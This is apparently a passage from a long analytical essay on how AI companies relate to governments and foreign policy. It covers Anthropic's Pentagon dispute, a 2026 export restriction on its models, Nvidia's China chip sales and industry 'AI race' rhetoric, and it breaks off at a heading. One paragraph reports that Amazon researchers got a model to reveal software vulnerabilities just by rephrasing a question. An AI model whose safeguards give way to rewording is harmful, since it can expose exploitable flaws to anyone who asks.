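As long as both rulings stand, the government can keep Claude out of the military's systems, including those that contractors supply, but it cannot bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. Some contractors may still stop dealing with Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also complains that contractors face greater uncertainty. If enough contractors are cautious, a narrow designation could have some of the effect of the broad boycott that Lin struck down.

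### The export restriction of June 2026

The government's next measure did not involve a contract. On June 2 Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which AI companies could show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that the department had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models and that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The company presumably could not tell reliably which of its users were foreign.

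Media reports traced the order to Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models. Its researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and the company reported this to the White House. Amazon's concern may have been sincere, but if the reports are right, a competitor's complaint can be enough to trigger this kind of government action.

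Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the restriction. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code. Several of these arguments concerned whether the flaw was dangerous, and the government had published no standard for judging this. The Atlantic Council concludes that the government can suspend a developer's main product with little warning, using criteria the public has never seen.

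The restriction did not keep Anthropic out of the market for good. By November it was selling a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public, and its revenue in the third quarter was 45% higher than in the second. Any concessions the company made to get there matter more for judging the government's leverage than the sales it lost in the meantime.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified outsiders two days before the shutdown. A testing law would also give the government power over Anthropic, but the company could at least plan for it.

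The June order is the clearest evidence that a company can get little of its revenue from the government and still not be independent of it. Losing the Defense Department as a customer directly threatened less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue run rate. The Commerce Department's order interrupted sales of Anthropic's two newest models to every customer, and the department would have had the same power if the government had never bought anything from the company.

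### A company with one main buyer

Lockheed Martin could not have refused the Defense Department in the same way. Private customers have no use for its fighter jets, and the company needs US government permission to sell them abroad. If the department stopped buying, Lockheed Martin would lose most of its business, even without a special designation.

Depending on one buyer also gives an arms maker some protection, because the buyer often depends on it in return. The US military could not replace the F-35 within hours, so it has a reason to keep the aircraft's maker in business. The War Department of the 1930s let arms makers export its newest designs partly for that reason. An arms maker may therefore have a strong position in bargaining over prices and quantities, even though it can hardly walk away. Anthropic had less protection. Hegseth told Amodei the department had many other suppliers,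 and OpenAI's quick agreement suggests he was right. Anthropic was free to give up the department's business, but it had little power to make the department accept its terms.

### Whether the refusal mattered

It seems that private income allowed Anthropic to refuse a military customer in this dispute, and that no pure arms maker could have done the same. The company gave up the contracts, fought the government in two courts and kept growing. But private income did not make refusal likely, since OpenAI also earned very little of its revenue from the military and still signed.

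The other reading is that the refusal changed little, because a competitor took the work and the state had other ways to punish the company. The evidence for this is stronger if we look at the effect on the military rather than on Anthropic. The department got an AI supplier on terms it accepted. Anthropic's limits were also narrow. Surveillance of Americans has little to do with relations between states, and the limit on autonomous weapons still let the military use Claude for cyber attacks and intelligence gathering against a foreign rival. If OpenAI could fully replace Anthropic, neither company's decision did much on its own to drive or restrain escalation, and the same may have been true of Electric Boat's sale to Peru.

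The replacement was not complete, however. Hegseth's order allowed up to six months for the transition, and by mid-June about a third of the department's AI work may still have been running on Anthropic's models. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, even though the Washington court had just left the designation in force. How much a refusal matters therefore depends heavily on how good the next supplier's model is. A developer well ahead of its rivals could deny the military something important for a while, but the government would then have more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

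The treatment of Anthropic may also influence companies that have never refused anything. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. Technology trade associations told Lin their members feared similar punishment. Such pressure pushes companies towards whatever the government in power wants. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted fewer limits on military uses of AI. A government that wanted to limit AI by agreement with China could use some of the same powers against companies that resisted.

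## Foreign customers and what AI companies want from foreign policy

A company that wants customers everywhere might want governments to get along, since hostile governments tend to ban each other's products. The same reasoning applies to arms makers, which have also sold worldwide. Vickers, Electric Boat and Boeing did so between the wars, and Lockheed Martin still gets about a quarter of its sales from foreign customers. Anthropic got about a third of its 2025 revenue from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Those shares are too close to explain why the two companies would want different things from foreign policy.

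It matters whether a company's foreign sales rise or fall when relations between countries get worse. An arms maker gains when its customers fear another country, but it may lose sales when they fear its home government. Lockheed Martin's foreign sales tend to rise. Germany decided to buy its F-35 within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the company had no Russian fighter sales to lose. But in March 2025, after President Trump had threatened Canada with tariffs and annexation, the Canadian government ordered a review of its own F-35 purchase.

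American companies sell, or could sell, to China, US allies, and countries that both Washington and Beijing court, such as the United Arab Emirates. The table shows the most likely effect on their sales if US-China relations worsen.

| Market | Arms maker | Chip maker | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None, because Washington already bans arms sales there | Can lose billions of dollars | Small, because American developers already stay out |
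| Allies | Orders usually rise | Small, or a rise if allies build their own data centres | Small, unless allies also come to distrust Washington |
| Countries both powers court | Orders rise if the buyers feel threatened | Depends on whether Washington promotes or restricts exports | Depends on whether Washington promotes or restricts exports |

So only the chip maker has a lot of money directly at stake in relations with China.

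### Sales by country

Nvidia shows how large those sales can be. The figures below come from *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual report, which groups customers by where they are headquartered.

| Financial year | Customers based in China | All customers | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| To January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
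| To January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but Nvidia's revenue there doubled in the second year of the restrictions. The company had designed weaker chips that complied with the rules, and demand for AI was booming. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a license to export one of these chips, the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

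Most of the fall in China's share over the following year came from growth elsewhere rather than from that decision. Revenue from American customers almost doubled. If Chinese sales had held at $25.0 billion, China's share would still have dropped to about 11%.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and Beijing would be unlikely to approve them. Their foreign sales are therefore mostly to US allies and to countries that both the United States and China court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that India was the company's second-largest market. He was referring to users, most of whom pay nothing, so the ranking does not show how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from abroad. It does suggest that OpenAI has much more to lose from a US quarrel with India than from one with China.

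### Nvidia's argument for selling to China

Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its argument is roughly that Chinese companies will develop AI with or without Nvidia, and that if they cannot buy its chips, they will buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Huawei would then have more money to improve its chips, and programmers would have more reason to write software for them. In time, Huawei could offer other countries a full alternative to American technology. On this view, selling to China keeps Chinese AI dependent on an American supplier.

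David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took much the same view. Transformer also reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, has opposed tighter controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. That drop is good evidence that Chinese chip makers had won customers, but weaker evidence that Chinese AI was no worse off, because the customers may have had to settle for fewer or slower chips.

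Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) disputes Nvidia's reasoning. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also points out that China was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began, so China would probably seek independence whatever the US did.

Both companies could be right, over different periods. Huawei may be unable to replace Nvidia for several years, but the controls may still help it become a stronger competitor afterwards. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this point in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Much of the argument about chips depends on how soon AI will transform national power. If that happens within two years, a temporary shortage of chips in China could be decisive. If it takes a decade or more, as Ding expects from the history of electricity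 and similar technologies, the risk of speeding up an independent Chinese chip industry matters much more.

### What Washington and Beijing allowed

Huang's lobbying seems to have worked in Washington. After a 2025 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the government began to consider license applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that this followed months of lobbying by Huang, and that Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan and were subject to a 25% tariff, which gave the American government its own financial interest in the trade.

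In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had so far arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so he was apparently not the obstacle.

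Beijing was the more reluctant government. It let in the first H200s that August under its own import licenses, also granted case by case. Each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

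Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. The China figure excludes other products, such as graphics cards for games, and is not directly comparable with the annual shares above. It was still more than investors had reason to expect, since Nvidia had left data-centre processors for China out of its August forecast.

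Nvidia then stopped shipping AI chips to China, although the US had approved the sales. Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive a week earlier, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

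Nvidia persuaded its own government but lost most of the sales anyway. Beijing's behaviour fits part of Nvidia's argument. If buying American chips makes Chinese companies dependent, a Chinese government that wants independence has a reason to refuse them. It had also seen Washington restrict chips in 2022, tighten the rules and then loosen them, so it could hardly count on a steady supply. According to Game Industry Library, Chinese regulators have also reached a preliminary finding that, by obeying American export rules and selling China weaker products, Nvidia broke the terms on which they had approved one of its takeovers.

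Nvidia is the clearest case of a company whose foreign sales give it an interest in a less hostile foreign policy. It also fits the old charge that arms makers sell to both sides better than any AI developer does. Chinese AI has military uses, and more chips could help China build more of it. Easing export controls can therefore reduce hostility between governments while speeding up a military build-up. The effect on the build-up depends on who gets the chips. An H200 that ByteDance uses to recommend videos adds nothing to China's armed forces, although it may free another chip for someone else.

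### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic has gone further than American law requires. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China, even if the customer operates elsewhere. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

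If the figure is roughly right, Anthropic gave up more than it expected to lose each year from the Defense Department, and perhaps about as much as it expected to earn from the whole public sector in 2026. But Amodei gave the figure in a statement defending the company's record on national security, at the height of its dispute with the Pentagon, so he had a reason to choose a high estimate. He also did not say over what period the company gave up the money.

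Anthropic set out its wider case in the *2028* paper, published on May 14, 2026, the week of Trump and Xi's summit in China. The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and democracies lead in AI by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese companies have caught up or taken the lead with the help of American chips, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for the technology.

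The argument depends on computing power being the main limit on Chinese developers. Anthropic thinks these developers have excellent researchers and stay close behind American companies by getting restricted chips through loopholes and by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It wants the government to stop both, and cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions.

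Its reasons are mostly about security. It says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that powerful AI would let the Communist Party repress people with fewer human enforcers. It also argues that a close race would make companies on both sides release models before testing them properly, while a large American lead would give everyone more time and make Beijing more willing to negotiate about safety.

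Ding doubts this last step in particular. He isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation with China, though he allows that they might be justified anyway. The evidence from the week of the summit is mixed. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. That supports Anthropic's argument, but Washington had also just loosened its controls on the H200, which may have helped bring about the talks.

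The controls also have no obvious end point. The paper describes the competition as a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. If so, Washington would have to keep China short of chips for as long as AI remained important, and Beijing has good reason to read the policy that way. The paper therefore argues for a more hostile policy in the sense that matters for escalation, even though Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and thinks its policy would make the world safer.

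### Who gains from tighter controls

Critics say that Anthropic is asking the government to hold back its competitors. Chip controls would weaken companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models are often much cheaper than Claude. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of distilling its models. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's technology from all three. Chip controls might also help Anthropic because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to American buyers.

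The policy could pay for itself even if it gave Anthropic only a small advantage over Chinese developers. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is likely to be about $53 billion. If weaker Chinese competition raised that by 1%, the gain would be about $530 million, which is probably as much as the company gave up by cutting off Chinese-owned customers. This comparison is rough, because sales to those customers would also have grown over time.

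On the other hand, Chinese developers did not take much revenue from Anthropic. The company says in the same paper that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the most advanced American ones. Its customers kept buying more in 2026 while cheap Chinese models were easy to get. The managers' views on China may well be sincere. In 2024, when Anthropic was a much smaller business, Amodei was already describing a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would deny rivals advanced chips.

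Ding, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, adds that Anthropic's language on distillation is broad enough to damage American AI companies too. Smaller American developers also train their models on the outputs of larger ones, and some use Chinese models. Perplexity, an American search company, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A loosely written rule against distillation might protect Anthropic from domestic competitors as well as foreign ones.

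We probably can't separate conviction from interest here, because both lead Anthropic to ask for the same thing. A better test would be a case where they conflict. The ban on Chinese-owned customers is one, but the loss Anthropic accepted was small for a company growing so fast. Supporting a security measure that cost it a large share of its sales to allies would be stronger evidence of conviction.

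When Anthropic wrote in 2025 about smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia publicly accused it of telling tall tales. The AI industry hardly has a shared position on foreign policy when two of its most valuable companies lobby against each other on the main issue, chip export controls.

### Selling American AI to third countries

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs. OpenAI presents the programme as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI and several other American companies agreed to build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati AI company.

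The American government wants much the same thing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting American chips, models and software together, and an executive order issued the same day set up a programme to promote these packages. Transformer reports that Sacks defined winning the AI race as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Anthropic's paper also supports exporting American AI, and lists global distribution as one of four fronts of the competition with China.

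This policy is more open than the one it replaced. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia opposed the rule, Anthropic wanted to strengthen parts of it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. So far, competition between Washington and Beijing has made American technology easier for these countries to buy.

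Selling AI to a third country can come with the condition that it exclude China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company had agreed, under American pressure, to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In its advice to the American government in March 2025, OpenAI similarly proposed selling freely to democracies while keeping China out of American AI altogether.

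Arms makers profited from rivalry between their customers, as Boeing did in China, whereas AI companies profit from rivalry between suppliers when they sell abroad. The US government helps OpenAI win a foreign contract because it fears that a Chinese company will win it otherwise, whether or not the customer fears anyone. Chile's new battleships alarmed Peru, but data centres in Abu Dhabi do not oblige neighbouring countries to build their own. This could change if armed forces come to depend on the data centres.

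Chip makers may gain when governments fear losing access to foreign AI. Some governments want AI systems on their own soil so that no foreign power can cut them off. Nvidia calls this sovereign AI and said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion of revenue from it that financial year. That is about what it went on to earn from all its Chinese customers. If allies of the United States buy chips because they no longer trust it, their distrust could raise Nvidia's sales while lowering OpenAI's.

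American developers encountered that problem in June 2026, when Washington's order against Anthropic's newest models also cut off customers in friendly countries. Linthicum, the cloud analyst, told Fortune that foreign customers might move towards domestic models, though he thought Europe had no real competitor to the American ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that the United States cannot use export controls to stop advanced AI from spreading. If they are right, restrictions on friendly customers would mainly cost American companies sales. The developers therefore have a strong interest in predictable access to allied markets, whatever they think of China.

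Competition over third countries may still worsen relations between the two powers. The Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference, held just as the plan came out, complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark about the government's wording, but it is rare direct evidence of how American policy looks from China, and it concerns a plan whose stated aim was to sell technology.

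OpenAI's position is less clear than its marketing suggests. Axios reports that during the May 2026 summit, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a worldwide system for governing AI that China might join. A company can compete with Chinese companies for customers in the Gulf and still want common safety rules with Beijing, just as airlines and aircraft makers compete with foreign rivals and want common safety rules. But a company that tells foreign governments to avoid authoritarian AI will find it harder to persuade China's government that it wants to cooperate.

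### MiniMax and Zhipu

Chinese developers also differ widely in what they need from abroad. MiniMax and Zhipu both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents describe nearly opposite businesses.

MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, more than 70% of it from outside mainland China, so the Chinese state could not have supplied most of it. The company sells mostly to consumers, through apps such as Talkie, in which users chat with fictional characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. If the United States banned Chinese AI apps, MiniMax would lose a valuable market. Judging only by their customers, MiniMax has more reason than Anthropic to want good relations between China and the United States.

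Zhipu earned most of its revenue in China. It took in 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025, roughly 85% of it from installing models on customers' own computers. This suits government bodies and state-owned companies, which often want to keep their data in-house, and Zhipu has sold to both. State-backed funds have also invested in it. These figures do not show how much of its revenue came from the state or the armed forces. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports to Zhipu, saying it had helped China's military modernise. Zhipu disputed this.

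American restrictions have hurt Zhipu but also brought it business. When Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, Zhipu quickly offered to move Claude's users to its own model and gave them free credit. Anthropic's decision thus sent customers to a Chinese competitor, just as Beijing's limits on the H200 send customers to Huawei. If each country shuts out the other's companies, developers on both sides may face less competition at home, and both may then have something to lose if relations improve.

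Zhipu also competes for government customers in other countries. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that Zhipu was trying to establish Chinese AI systems in emerging markets before American or European rivals could. OpenAI was a competitor that wanted its own systems in the same markets.

Both Chinese companies were tiny at the time. At its October 2026 run rate, Anthropic takes in about as much in six hours as MiniMax earned in those nine months. DeepSeek and Alibaba are more serious competitors, and Alibaba has a large business to support its AI work. The listing documents still show that being Chinese does not determine whether a developer wants openness or protection.

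### Why companies want different policies

A Chinese AI developer is a potential customer for Nvidia but a competitor for Anthropic, which probably explains most of the difference in what the two companies want from foreign policy. Nvidia favours open trade with China because it sells something that China's AI industry needs. Since that industry makes the same kind of product as Anthropic, Anthropic can tolerate China's exclusion or even profit from it.

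The number of foreign customers matters less than where they are. Anthropic could raise its foreign share from a third to a half by selling more in Japan, Britain and India, without gaining any business in China. It would then have more reason to care about American relations with those three countries, but not with China. A company with most of its sales abroad may still support an embargo on a country where it sells nothing.

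Governments can also take this choice away from companies. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and for most of 2026 Washington agreed, but Beijing did not want to buy much. If Nvidia's managers conclude that the Chinese market will not come back, the company will have less interest in open trade, since it already earns about 98% of its revenue from other sales. It could then put more effort into selling to third countries, which Washington is glad to support. Trade restrictions can therefore leave fewer people lobbying against them.

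Commercial interest leaves some room for managers' beliefs. Anthropic and OpenAI are both shut out of China and face the same Chinese competitors, yet in the week of the summit Anthropic called for stricter controls while OpenAI talked about bringing China into a global system. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI has also wanted to keep American AI out of China, but a theory based only on customers would not predict any difference.

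Even a developer with no Chinese customers has strong reasons to avoid a war. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that worse relations with China could shrink the markets it can serve, and that a conflict or blockade around Taiwan could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. The chip risk is hard to dismiss, even though companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Anthropic can tolerate a more hostile policy towards China as long as it stops well short of a conflict that would cut off its chips. Its managers would have to trust governments to keep the policy from leading to such a conflict.

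## What companies use talk of an AI race with China to obtain

Nvidia and Anthropic want nearly opposite rules for selling chips to China, and both say their preferred rules would help America win. Companies can use race rhetoric, meaning public claims that a country is in an AI race with a rival and must win it, to support almost any request to a government. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that this was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

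Critics usually say that AI companies talk about China mainly to avoid regulation. If they are right, the companies' aims differ from those of the old arms makers. A shipyard that wanted cruiser orders needed a military build-up, whereas an AI company that wants to stop a safety law in California only needs lawmakers to worry about China long enough to vote the law down.

### Useful, sincere or true

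Claims about an AI race with China can be accurate even when they benefit the speaker, and people often sincerely believe things that are good for their business. So it helps to ask separately what the speaker stood to gain, whether the speaker believed the claim, and whether the evidence supported it.

One of the clearer cases of a company exaggerating the race with China dates from 2017. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told people in American intelligence that OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete with an "AGI Manhattan Project" that he said China had begun. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, and the Manhattan Project was the American programme to build the atomic bomb. One official later concluded that Altman was just using the claim as a sales pitch, though that doesn't prove Altman disbelieved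 it. China did publish a seriously ambitious plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but it was an openly announced industrial plan, not a crash programme to build AGI.

It is usually harder to judge whether someone believes a claim than whether the claim is accurate. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Those investments don't show whether he believed the essay, because he could also have made them if he only wanted other people to believe it.

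The evidence of what officials believed is somewhat better. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior aides came back to China, whatever the aides said in public. The aides probably meant what they said, although talking to journalists is also a way of persuading people.

Companies ask for five main things in the name of the race:

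- military contracts, on the argument that China's armed forces are adopting AI
- lighter rules, on the argument that Chinese companies face fewer of them
- public help, such as faster permits for data centres or permission to train models on copyrighted books, on the argument that China supports its own companies
- export controls, on the argument that Chinese developers depend on American chips
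- freedom to export, on the argument that other countries will otherwise buy from China

### Facebook in 2018 and California in 2024

Facebook was citing competition with China to argue for lighter rules before most people had heard of OpenAI. In April 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Although he had jogged around Tiananmen Square two years earlier in a publicity stunt meant to please the Chinese government, Zuckerberg now warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said the United States would fall behind competitors working under different rules if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), his notes for the hearing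 also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was warning about talk of an "AI arms race". It found that the loudest talk came mostly from technology companies and the American defence establishment.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to tell their representatives that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in an essay against AI regulation that the greatest single risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

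Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but it is hard to attribute the veto largely to the China argument. In his veto message, he mainly objected that the bill covered the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. Opponents had also raised other worries, including the effect on start-ups.

China regulates AI too, which further weakens the argument for lighter rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Abiri notes that Beijing softened these rules before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement, apparently to help its developers. American companies may still face requirements that Chinese ones don't, but a safety law in California would not have made them the only ones regulated.

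### The campaign against state AI laws

After SB 1047, the industry sought to have Congress override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states regulating AI, in a large budget bill. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who said the country was in a race with China and "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the ban used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, had recently called a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" and said the United States should beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting European-style regulation.

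The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Talk of a race with China was widespread in Washington that year, but it did not persuade senators to stop their own states from making laws.

The Trump administration kept trying to override state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order that December and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. States continued to pass AI laws. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and their bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, included federal safety rules for the most advanced models. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. The override therefore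 gained a Democratic sponsor partly because an American model looked dangerous, and only after its supporters had agreed to add regulation.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, helped pay for the campaign outside Congress by funding the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a rush of uncoordinated state laws would slow American innovation and let China pull ahead.

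Kelly later applied the same argument to diplomacy. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington in spring 2026 and called for international cooperation on AI regulation, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". A group that campaigns against state laws has no obvious commercial need to attack talks between American and Chinese scientists. But once it has told the public that regulation helps China, it can easily use that claim against anyone who wants to regulate AI together with China. This comes closer to the old charge that arms makers sabotaged disarmament than anything in the argument about state laws, though Kelly was criticising a panel discussion, not a treaty.

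In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one for California. By comparison, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave a total of $5 million to Trump's inauguration fund, $1 million each.

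The fund's receipts show how much its donors wanted friendly lawmakers in the 2026 midterms, but not whether voters cared about China. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but that wasn't necessarily a defeat for the fund, which backs candidates of both parties.

Ordinary lobbying has also grown quickly. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that federal lobbying on AI rose by 265% in the three years to 2025. That year, the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55 and Amazon 48. All 30 of the largest lobbying clients were companies or their trade groups. These figures cover every AI issue, from health care to finance, so they don't measure how often companies mention China.

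Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the 21 witnesses by background, most of whom represented the technology industry, and then traced the themes in their arguments. She found that witnesses used shared ideas about progress and national strength to argue for particular kinds of regulation and to present the alternatives as unworkable or even anti-American. The study shows that nationalist arguments about AI rules were common, but it cannot show how much they influenced the senators. Another researcher might also have sorted the same testimony differently.

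### Military contracts

The companies that most clearly used race rhetoric to seek military contracts were not AI developers. One of them, Scale AI, prepares the data that developers use to train their models and also works for the military. In 2023 its then chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant total spending, this was almost certainly wrong, because American companies invest far more in AI than Chinese ones. It may have been closer to the truth for some kinds of government spending. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan.

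Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has similarly said that either America will own AI or its adversaries China and Russia will. Palantir and Scale AI both pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the department's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

The evidence that this rhetoric won the contracts is thin, although the pattern looks like what the merchants-of-death thesis describes. Scale AI got its 2022 deal before Wang testified, and Palantir's $10 billion is a ceiling, so the government may pay much less. The government had also been making the same argument to the companies. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned of China's ambitions while urging technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a government commission led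 by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Schmidt and several other commissioners came from the industry, so it is hard to tell whether the companies were persuading the government, the government was recruiting the companies, or, more likely, both.

AI developers have also used race rhetoric to explain publicly why they take on military work. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google had made the pledge after staff protests, so employees were an important audience for the new explanation. In December 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared on television with a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril and said that America had to lead in AI because its adversaries were going to use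 the technology too. Neither Google nor OpenAI much needed the money from military work, since private customers provided most of their revenue.

In 2017, OpenAI was a small non-profit research organisation with no product to sell, and a few billion dollars from the government would have transformed it. Once it was selling ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people, it had less reason to ask the government for money and more to ask for favourable laws.

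### OpenAI's wish list of March 2025

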